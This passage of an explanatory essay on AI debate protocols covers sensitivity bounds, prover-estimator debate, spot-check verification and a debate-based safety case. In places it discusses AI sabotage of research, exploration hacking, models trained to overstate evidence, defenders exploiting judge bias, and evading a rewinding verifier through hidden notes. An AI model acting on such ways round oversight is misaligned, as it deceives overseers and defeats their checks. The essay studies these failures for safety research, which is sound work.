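Kulkarni and Tal credit the fractional measure to two independent 2013 works, one by Tal and one by Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. It matches, up to a constant factor, a quantity that Aaronson had studied in *Quantum Certificate Complexity*. Aaronson asked how many random checks a verifier who is given a complete list of answers needs to make to tell whether the conclusion drawn from them is right. A challenger facing a defender's list of subclaims has nearly the same problem. The measure is also equivalent to the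 stability condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in prover-estimator debate.

### From one round to the whole debate

Suppose the debate has reached a false claim. If the defender's answers don't fit the rule, or ρ is above the limit, the defender loses. Otherwise, the defender's wrong answers form a sensitive block, and the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. When it does, the next round is about another false claim.

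This holds in every round, whatever the defender did earlier. The chance that the debate stays on false claims for d rounds, or that the defender loses before then, is therefore at least

(1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ^(−d).

If the last claim is false, the judge rejects it. A single run of the debate therefore catches a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), where ρ is the agreed limit. This is the protocol's *soundness* theorem.

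The *completeness* theorem covers true claims. The defender always wins if it can find decompositions within the limit at every level and correctly answer every subclaim in them. The challenger can then only pick true subclaims, and the judge accepts the leaf.

Repeating the debate therefore doesn't hurt an honest defender, at least in theory. The two sides can run it many times, and a single loss by the defender shows that something was wrong. The table assumes 99 subclaims per list and a limit of 4.

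| Rounds | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer in one run | Runs needed for a 95% chance | Leaves in the full tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 | About 9.5 billion |
| 10 | About 1 in a million | About 3.1 million | About 90 billion billion |

With three rounds, the judge looks at 191 leaves instead of nearly a million, but the computation needed still quadruples with every extra round. Li and colleagues describe the choice of limit as a trade-off between allowing more sensitive arguments and using more computation to check them.

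Most of this saving comes from banning fragile arguments rather than from choosing the probabilities carefully. With 66 supporting papers, a challenger that picked with equal probability from all 99 would still find an error at least 17% of the time. In the earlier example, where random choices reached the false leaf only once in 100,000 debates, every list of ten had exactly one false subclaim. The new protocol bans arguments in which that could happen, unless the limit on ρ is at least ten.

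Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both sides, meaning it is the best policy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee applies to each question separately, not just on average, but for the defender it covers only claims with a sufficiently stable decomposition.

### When every subclaim must be true

The worst case is the rule that all subclaims must be true. If the defender asserts q subclaims, each one is a sensitive block by itself, because one false subclaim makes the whole claim false. Each must therefore have a weight of at least 1, so ρ = q.

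The challenger can then do no better than choose each branch with equal probability, which guarantees only a q^(−d) chance of catching a false claim. It would need about q^d runs, the number of leaves, to have a good chance of catching one. The classic form of the argument therefore has no advantage over checking every leaf.

For example, when each round halves a long computation, each list has only two subclaims, so ρ is 2. Even a value this low compounds to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, over the ten rounds needed for a computation of 1,024 steps. A challenger that has run the same computation needs one debate to find the error, while one that relies on these probabilities may need thousands.

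The sensitivity depends on the defender's answers as well as on the rule. Suppose the rule is that all ten subclaims must be true, and the defender says the claim is false because the third subclaim is false. Then ρ is 1. The defender's conclusion can be wrong only if the defender is wrong about the third subclaim, so the challenger knows which subclaim to challenge.

Different rounds can also use different rules. In the papers example, the defender might need to support the subclaim that a particular paper is correct and supports the assumption, perhaps by claiming that its data are genuine, its analysis is sound and its results apply to the case at hand. If the defender lists ten such requirements, all of which must hold, the second round has a ρ of 10 even though the first had a ρ of 4. The guaranteed probability of catching a false claim over both rounds is then only 1 in 40. If the limit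 on ρ is 4, the defender loses in the second round, however many papers support the assumption.

A defender can sometimes keep a strict requirement without raising ρ much. Suppose it adds to the list of papers a subclaim that the assumption is justified if most of these papers support it. The challenger can then dispute the inference, as in the earlier repair, but the other subclaims still need only a majority. The new subclaim gets a weight of 1, so ρ rises from about 3.9 to 4.9. Requiring every paper to be right as well would have raised it to 67.

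### Hidden errors and long proofs

The limit on ρ also restricts obfuscated arguments. Suppose the limit is 4 and the debate has three rounds. A defender who claims that RSA-2048 is prime has to assert that every range of possible factors contains no factor, so it can list at most four ranges per round. In three rounds it can divide the possible factors into at most 64 ranges, each far too large for the judge to check.

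But an honest defender with a correct mathematical proof faces the same restriction. If the proof has 1,000 steps and all of them must be right, three rounds are too few to separate the steps. Five rounds are enough, since 4⁵ is 1,024, but the judge would then need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of catching a false proof. Checking every step directly would take only 1,000 checks.

A defender might try to make such an argument less sensitive by supplying more evidence. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) suggest in *How to Avoid Debate* that people may be able to make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against a judge's mistakes, but every step must still be right. If ten subclaims must all be true and three people judge each one, two false judgements about one subclaim are enough to support a false claim. The best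 weights are then ½ for each of the 30 judgements, so ρ for the whole set is 15, compared with 10 when each subclaim had one judgement.

Extra evidence helps more when it gives independent reasons for the conclusion. A historian with five separate sources for a date can be wrong about one and still have support from the others, but a proof that depends on a lemma fails if the lemma is false, even if five people have checked it.

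### Could another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better than theirs. Suppose every decomposition in a tree of depth d has a sensitivity of at least ρ. Any method that reaches the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε must then ask for at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

human judgements. With ρ = 4, three rounds and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 58. Their protocol needs at most 191 to catch a false claim with 95% probability, so it is within a factor of about three.

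To favour the judge, the proof treats the judge and an honest challenger as one *checker*, which sees the whole tree of subclaims at once and can question the defender without limit. The checker still can't tell which leaves are false without asking for human judgements.

To see why, suppose every answer in a tree is right. We make the top claim false by changing the truth of one sensitive block of subclaims, choosing the block so that each subclaim becomes wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. We then do the same beneath every subclaim that has become wrong. After d levels, each leaf is wrong with probability at most ρ^(−d).

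A checker that looks at m leaves therefore finds a wrong one with probability at most m × ρ^(−d). If it finds none, and the defender says the same things whether or not the claim is true, the checker has seen exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true, so it has no basis for a different verdict. The same multiplication appears in the mathematical theory of combined functions. Li and colleagues note that results in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) already imply a similar bound when the leaves are independent.

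More conversation with the defender wouldn't help. Aaronson reports a related result by Raz and colleagues, who found that interacting with someone who knows all the answers, for any number of rounds, doesn't change the number of queries needed.

The bound depends on the leaves being different questions. If ten subclaims must all be true but each depends only on whether the same photograph is genuine, one judgement settles them all. Subclaims in real arguments often share evidence in this way, so those arguments may be easier to check than the formula suggests.

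### Treating human judgement as a black box

The most important assumption is that the protocol can use human judgement only by asking people questions. It has no access to how people reach their answers, and no answer can be deduced from another. Theorists say that such a protocol treats judgement as a *black box*, or an oracle.

Without this restriction, much stronger methods exist. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that this result doesn't carry over to computations that include queries to an oracle, because the verifier would have to know what goes on inside the oracle. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement.

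Chen and colleagues show that a single query to the oracle would almost always be enough to catch a lie if a low-degree polynomial described all the oracle's answers. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so if the prover lies about even one answer, its polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere. A verifier that compares the two at one point chosen at random from a trillion has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of missing the lie.

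However, the random point usually won't correspond to a real question. We can extend a database mathematically to include such points, but there is no obvious way to ask a person for their judgement at a point between two questions. Chen and colleagues present this result as a first step towards oracles that simple machine learning models can learn. If human judgement were regular enough in that way, the lower bound wouldn't apply.

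Using fewer human judgements also doesn't necessarily make the search easier. Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgement for such a tree, but the debaters' work would still grow in proportion to the number of leaves, q^d.

### Does the challenger need to be an AI?

To follow this protocol, the challenger has to understand the structure of an argument but not its subject. It needs the aggregation rule and the defender's answers, and it has to solve the linear program. Unlike the challenger in the 2018 theorem, it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

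Even the calculation can be difficult for an unusual rule. Ten subclaims have at most 1,023 sensitive blocks, which a computer can list instantly, but 99 subclaims may have more than 10²⁹. A majority vote is easy because the supporting papers are interchangeable. For other long lists of subclaims, the two sides may need a rule with a similar pattern.

An ordinary computer program could therefore play the challenger in many of these debates. This is a strength, since the guarantee doesn't require a second AI as capable as the first. But a capable challenger's knowledge doesn't strengthen the guarantee either. GPT-5.4, for example, probably located errors in olympiad proofs far more often than a random choice of step would have, and random choice works especially badly on proofs. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could get past their bound by using the challenger's ability to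 solve the same problems as the defender.

Chen and colleagues dispense with the second AI altogether. They are concerned that debate needs two equally capable AIs, at least one of which is truthful. Their alternative works if a computation is *robust*, meaning that its result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. In one version:

1. The AI carries out the whole computation and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of all the questions and answers.
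2. It proves, with a standard cryptographic method, that those answers lead to the result it claims.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε of the answers at random and checks them against human judgement.

If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the spot checks miss all the errors with probability at most 1/e², or about 14%. If fewer are wrong, the result is still right because the computation is robust. With ε at 5%, the verifier needs 40 human judgements, even if the computation uses a million.

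Li and colleagues show that robustness of this kind is a special case of low sensitivity, since it implies that ρ is at most about 1/ε. Their own condition also covers some arguments that aren't robust. The fossil argument isn't robust, because one error about contamination can overturn it, but its ρ is only 2.5. Their protocol also lets the defender invent each decomposition as the debate proceeds, while Chen and colleagues' protocol requires the whole computation to be specified at the start.

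Neither method works for every problem. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient single-prover method can cover all computations that use an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

The random choice must also come after the defender has committed to its answers. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) considers proofs that the prover sends in one piece and the verifier then checks by a fixed procedure. Under some further technical conditions, the verifier can't check such a proof with far fewer queries than the computation uses, even if the computation is robust. A prover who can predict which answers the verifier will check can put its errors elsewhere, and a defender who could predict the challenger's draw could do the same.

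### What an honest defender must supply

These rules move much of the burden from the challenger to the defender. For a true claim, the defender has to find a stable decomposition in every round, down to the leaves, and answer every subclaim correctly. One suitable tree of subclaims is enough, even if other ways of arguing for the claim are fragile. But with 99 subclaims per list and three rounds, each run requires 297 answers.

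The completeness theorem assumes that all of an honest defender's answers are right. Suppose instead that 1% are wrong. In the last round alone, there is about a 1% chance that the challenger picks a wrong answer and the judge rejects it. A defender with a false claim may lose as few as one run in 64, or 1.6%. These rates are so close that a single loss would no longer be good evidence of a false claim. The honest defender would have at most about a 15% chance of winning 191 runs in a row.

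The protocol favours arguments that can survive a few errors, but a defender making such an argument can still lose because of one error. If two of the 66 papers turn out not to support the assumption, the claim is still true, but the defender can lose the debate over either paper.

Close questions create a different problem. Suppose that 52 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so the claim is true. An honest defender would have a ρ of about 17 and would lose immediately if the limit were 4. If it said that 66 papers did, its argument would pass the check, and the challenger would have only a 21% chance of picking one of the 14 false subclaims in the first round. Unless the defender has another way to argue for the claim, it does better by exaggerating. Training on many such questions could therefore teach a model to overstate its evidence.

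Raising the limit to 18 would let this honest defender win with the true figure, but it would also reduce the guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in a three-round debate from 1 in 64 to 1 in 5,832.

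## What changes if the defender chooses the branch instead?

A challenger that can't tell which subclaim is false can say how likely each one is to be true and let the defender choose the branch, rather than picking one at random itself. Prover-estimator debate works this way, with the defender as the "prover" and the challenger as the "estimator". Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026, with three more authors.

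To win under the new payoffs, the defender has to find a subclaim whose probability the challenger got wrong, and say whether that probability is too high or too low. A dishonest defender can still lead the debate to a subclaim that happens to be true, but this isn't enough to win.

### One hidden error among ten

Suppose a defender supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. A challenger that had to pick a branch would find the false one in only one debate out of ten. When the defender picks the branch, the challenger instead states that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false.

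The defender picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If the judge decides this subclaim next, the defender gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying that 90% is too high only reverses the signs. The same happens with any number q of subclaims if the challenger gives each a 1/q chance of being false. A defender also gains nothing on average by splitting the possible factors of RSA-2048 into two ranges, because the challenger says each range is 50% likely to contain the smaller factor.

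The result is different if the defender knows where the error is, because it can then pick one of the nine true subclaims, say that 90% is too low, and gain 0.1 every time. A reader raised this case in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. Irving replied that the challenger has to know what the defender knows. He thought this was achievable if the two were similar models and the challenger could see the defender's thoughts or context, but not if the defender was a stronger or very different model.

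### The payoffs of a full debate

The game is zero-sum, and its payoffs depend on the number of rounds d and on r = 1/ρ, where ρ is the same sensitivity measure as before.

At the start, the defender says whether the claim is true or false, and the challenger gives a probability p that it is true. The system draws "true" with probability p and "false" otherwise. If the draw matches the defender's answer, the defender receives r^(d+1). The rounds then count down from k = d to k = 1:

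1. The defender says whether p is too low (+1), too high (−1) or about right (0), and lists its subclaims.
2. The challenger gives probabilities for the answers to all the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The system draws a set of answers from these probabilities and applies the aggregation rule. The result is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The defender receives r^k × (+1, −1 or 0) × (result − p).
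4. The defender picks a subclaim for the next round, and the challenger's probability for it becomes the new p.

After the last round, the judge decides the leaf claim. The payoff uses the same formula, with the judge's verdict as the result and without the factor of r.

Step 3 compares the challenger's probabilities with one another, without using human judgement. If the challenger called a claim 20% likely but then gives the subclaims probabilities that imply the claim is 90% likely, a defender who said "too low" gains 0.7 × r^k on average.

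A dishonest challenger can avoid this by keeping its lies consistent. Suppose a true claim rests on a two-thirds majority of papers, so ρ is 4, and the challenger says the claim is only 20% likely. It can add that, with 80% probability, a random quarter of the supporting papers are wrong, which would be just enough to overturn the majority. On this account, each supporting paper is 80% likely to be right, so the error shrinks from 80 percentage points on the claim to 20 on each paper. If the next subclaim also rests on a two-thirds majority, the same trick reduces the error to 5 points.

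| Stage | Challenger's probability | Result it is compared with | Weight | Defender's average gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | The defender's answer, "true" | 1/64 | 0.003 |
| First round | 20% | 20%, from the subclaims | 1/16 | 0 |
| Second round | 80% | 80%, from the subclaims | 1/4 | 0 |
| Judge | 95% | True | 1 | 0.05 |

The defender gains about 0.053 in total. If the challenger had honestly said 100%, the defender would have gained only 1/64, or about 0.016. Dropping the lie in the first round would have been about as bad for the challenger, because the defender would have gained 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05. The error can shrink by at most a factor of four per round, but the weight grows by a factor of four, so delay doesn't help the challenger.

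### Completeness, soundness and the challenger's computation

This argument relies on the decomposition being *stable*. Suppose the challenger's probability for each subclaim is off by at most e. The decomposition is ρ-stable if the rule then returns the wrong answer with probability at most ρe, no matter how the errors depend on one another.

Let V be the defender's total payoff. The completeness theorem covers a defender that can answer every subclaim in a stable tree. Whatever the challenger does, and however much computing power it has, the defender can guarantee an average payoff of

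E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1).

The soundness theorem covers all defenders, including dishonest ones with unstable arguments. For every defender strategy there is a challenger strategy for which, averaged over the questions,

E[V] ≤ P(the defender's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a small allowance that the challenger can reduce by computing more. With two rounds and ρ = 4, a defender that is always right can earn at least 1/64, while one that is right 90% of the time can earn at most 0.9/64 + η. These bounds guarantee an advantage for honesty only if η is less than 0.1/64, or about 0.0016.

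The challenger's strategy is a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate can consult the defender's strategy. The challenger has to assign a probability to every combination of answers, and q subclaims have 2^q combinations. Each extra subclaim therefore multiplies the bound by slightly more than eight. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for the 99 papers. The bound also grows with depth. With a ρ of 4, η has to shrink by a factor of four for each extra round, which multiplies the size by 16.

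These are upper limits, and a real challenger might need much less. But the theorem guarantees a practical challenger only for short lists of subclaims. The random challenger in Li and colleagues' protocol needs only simple arithmetic for all 99 papers.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a challenger that considers every combination of answers equally likely. They look for a way this defender could tell the challenger's probabilities from the truth, adjust the probabilities to remove that advantage, and repeat. After a limited number of adjustments, the defender can no longer gain much. Nobody could do this in practice, because every adjustment uses the correct answers. The proof shows that a suitable challenger exists, but one would have to be found in training some other way.

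### What the correction changed

The 2025 version defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version uses each subclaim's marginal (overall) probability.

Suppose all 99 papers really support a claim. The challenger says there is a 90% chance that they all do and a 10% chance that none do. The marginal probability that each paper supports the claim is then 90%, which is only 10 points off. But if the first paper doesn't support the claim, the conditional probability that the second does is 0%, which is as far off as possible.

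The old definition covered only challengers whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right, so it excluded this one. That matters because the errors here are linked and change the majority 10% of the time. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would almost never change.

The 2025 definition also required ρ below 1, so that errors would shrink on the way up the tree. With marginal probabilities, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that some set of errors could overturn, because the challenger can always say that those errors occur together. Even a unanimous vote of 99 papers has a ρ of about 2. The corrected protocol lets errors grow by a factor of ρ per level and compensates by increasing the payoffs at the same rate.

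### Who has to find the error?

If the defender chooses the branch, it has to find an error in the challenger's probabilities, whereas a challenger who chooses has to find an error in the defender's subclaims. If neither can find an error, a dishonest defender gains almost nothing when it chooses the branch but usually wins when the challenger chooses.

Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a software change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but neither its author nor the reviewer can say where. A reviewer who had to choose a branch would need to point to a bug. In prover-estimator debate, the reviewer can instead give low probabilities to the author's claims, and the author has to supply enough reliable tests to make those probabilities look unreasonable.

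If the defender chooses the branch, some honest defenders can't make their case. Barnes noted that the definition in the 2025 version ruled out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but when all q subclaims must be true, ρ is q and the guaranteed payoff is only 1/q^(d+1). With ten subclaims and five rounds, that is one millionth. If the challenger could reliably spot a false step, these proofs would be usable under the original rule. Giving the defender the choice is therefore worthwhile only when the challenger can't do this.

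Barnes admired the technical work but thought it should not change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. It was always possible to reject every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting honest arguments that look similar, and Barnes did not think the protocol solved the original examples. This seems right for RSA-2048, because the protocol stops a defender from profiting by falsely calling the number prime but doesn't help an honest defender whose only argument is long and fragile.

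Jacob Pfau of the UK's AI Security Institute suggested a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and they debate whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau was unsure what independent evidence about which is more natural would look like.

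Whoever chooses the branch also chooses which leaf the judge sees. Another reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post imagined a judge who rates negatively worded claims as improbable and positively worded ones as probable. The defender writes the subclaims, so it can word them to make the judge contradict themselves. The challenger then cannot both predict the judge's answers correctly and stay consistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue and added that it could lead to wrong answers even if the judge looked at every branch. When the claim is true, a challenger that chooses the branch can similarly exploit the judge's errors by heading for a true leaf that the judge is likely to reject.

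### Averages and equilibria

In the example with ten subclaims, the dishonest defender comes out slightly ahead in nine debates out of ten and loses heavily in the tenth. The payoffs are right on average, but one debate doesn't reveal who was honest. Under Li and colleagues' rules, a single loss shows that something was wrong. Their guarantee also covers every question, while the soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate allows the challenger to do badly on some questions if it does well enough on others.

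The two protocols also differ in whether the challenger must adapt to the defender. Li and colleagues' challenger follows the same policy against every defender. In prover-estimator debate, the challenger's probabilities have to suit the particular defender it faces, and may need to change for another. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader (here the defender) commits to a strategy, anticipating that the follower (the challenger) will respond to it as well as possible.

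They prove that if the defender can almost always find stable decompositions and answer their subclaims, its answers are correct with probability greater than 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. For an ε of 1%, that is more than 95%. "Approximate" means that neither player could gain more than a small amount by changing its strategy, and the result requires this amount to be below ε/ρ^(d+1). With the same ε, two rounds and a ρ of 4, that limit is about 0.00016, while the last stage alone can be worth up to 1, so training would have to come very close to the best possible play.

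To approach such an equilibrium, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the challenger several times for each update to the defender. Guan and Hou updated the challenger five times as often as the defender when training their small Llama models. The smallest model's accuracy as a challenger stayed around 60%, and the defender hardly changed from its starting model. Training an 8-billion-parameter version for 120 iterations took four days and produced similar results.

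Guan and Hou say that this failure doesn't refute the protocol. Their experiment can't establish their explanation, a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from them, because the challenger didn't learn from the payoffs. Training instead used stronger models' labels for the subclaims and penalised the squared difference between each label and the challenger's probability. The challenger failed at this easier task, so the experiment didn't properly test the incentives.

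### A safety case that depends on the protocol

Developers write a *safety case* to show, step by step and with evidence, why a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote one in outline with prover-estimator debate in mind, a month before the protocol was public. In Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an AI company uses an agent for its own research and wants to be sure that the agent won't sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. The argument makes four claims:

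1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
4. The few remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm, partly because the agent works in an isolated data centre.

The protocol supports the first two. For the first, Buhl and colleagues ask for a proof that the challenger needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the defender. The soundness theorem meets this condition if the lists of subclaims are short, but not if they grow with the problem.

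For the second claim, debate has to give nearly the same answers as a judge who examined every branch, and small errors must not change those answers, so the case needs stability here. Buhl and colleagues weren't sure how to show stability, so they left the space for evidence blank. They argue that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, because the protocol would return no answer to an unstable question.

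They are more worried about subclaims that use the same term in different senses, as in the iceberg debate. Cross-examination addresses this problem, but prover-estimator debate does not. They also don't know how to rule out *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong case of this kind.

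### Doing without an opponent

Unlike all these protocols, the ones for robust computations that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026 have no second player, so nobody chooses a branch and the verifier relies on random spot checks. Spot checks are harder to carry out when later questions depend on earlier answers, because the AI could change its account of the earlier answers to suit whatever the verifier asks. One of their protocols prevents this by making the AI send short summaries of its questions and answers, called checksums, before the checks begin.

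The protocols still require much more work from the verifier than debate does. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, a follow-up from October 2026, reduces that work by having the verifier restore the AI to a saved state before each question, so its answer can't depend on the other questions. Cross-examination uses saved copies for the same purpose. In a test where a simple classifier of handwritten digits stood in for human judgement, the verifier consulted the classifier a median of about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't also restore.
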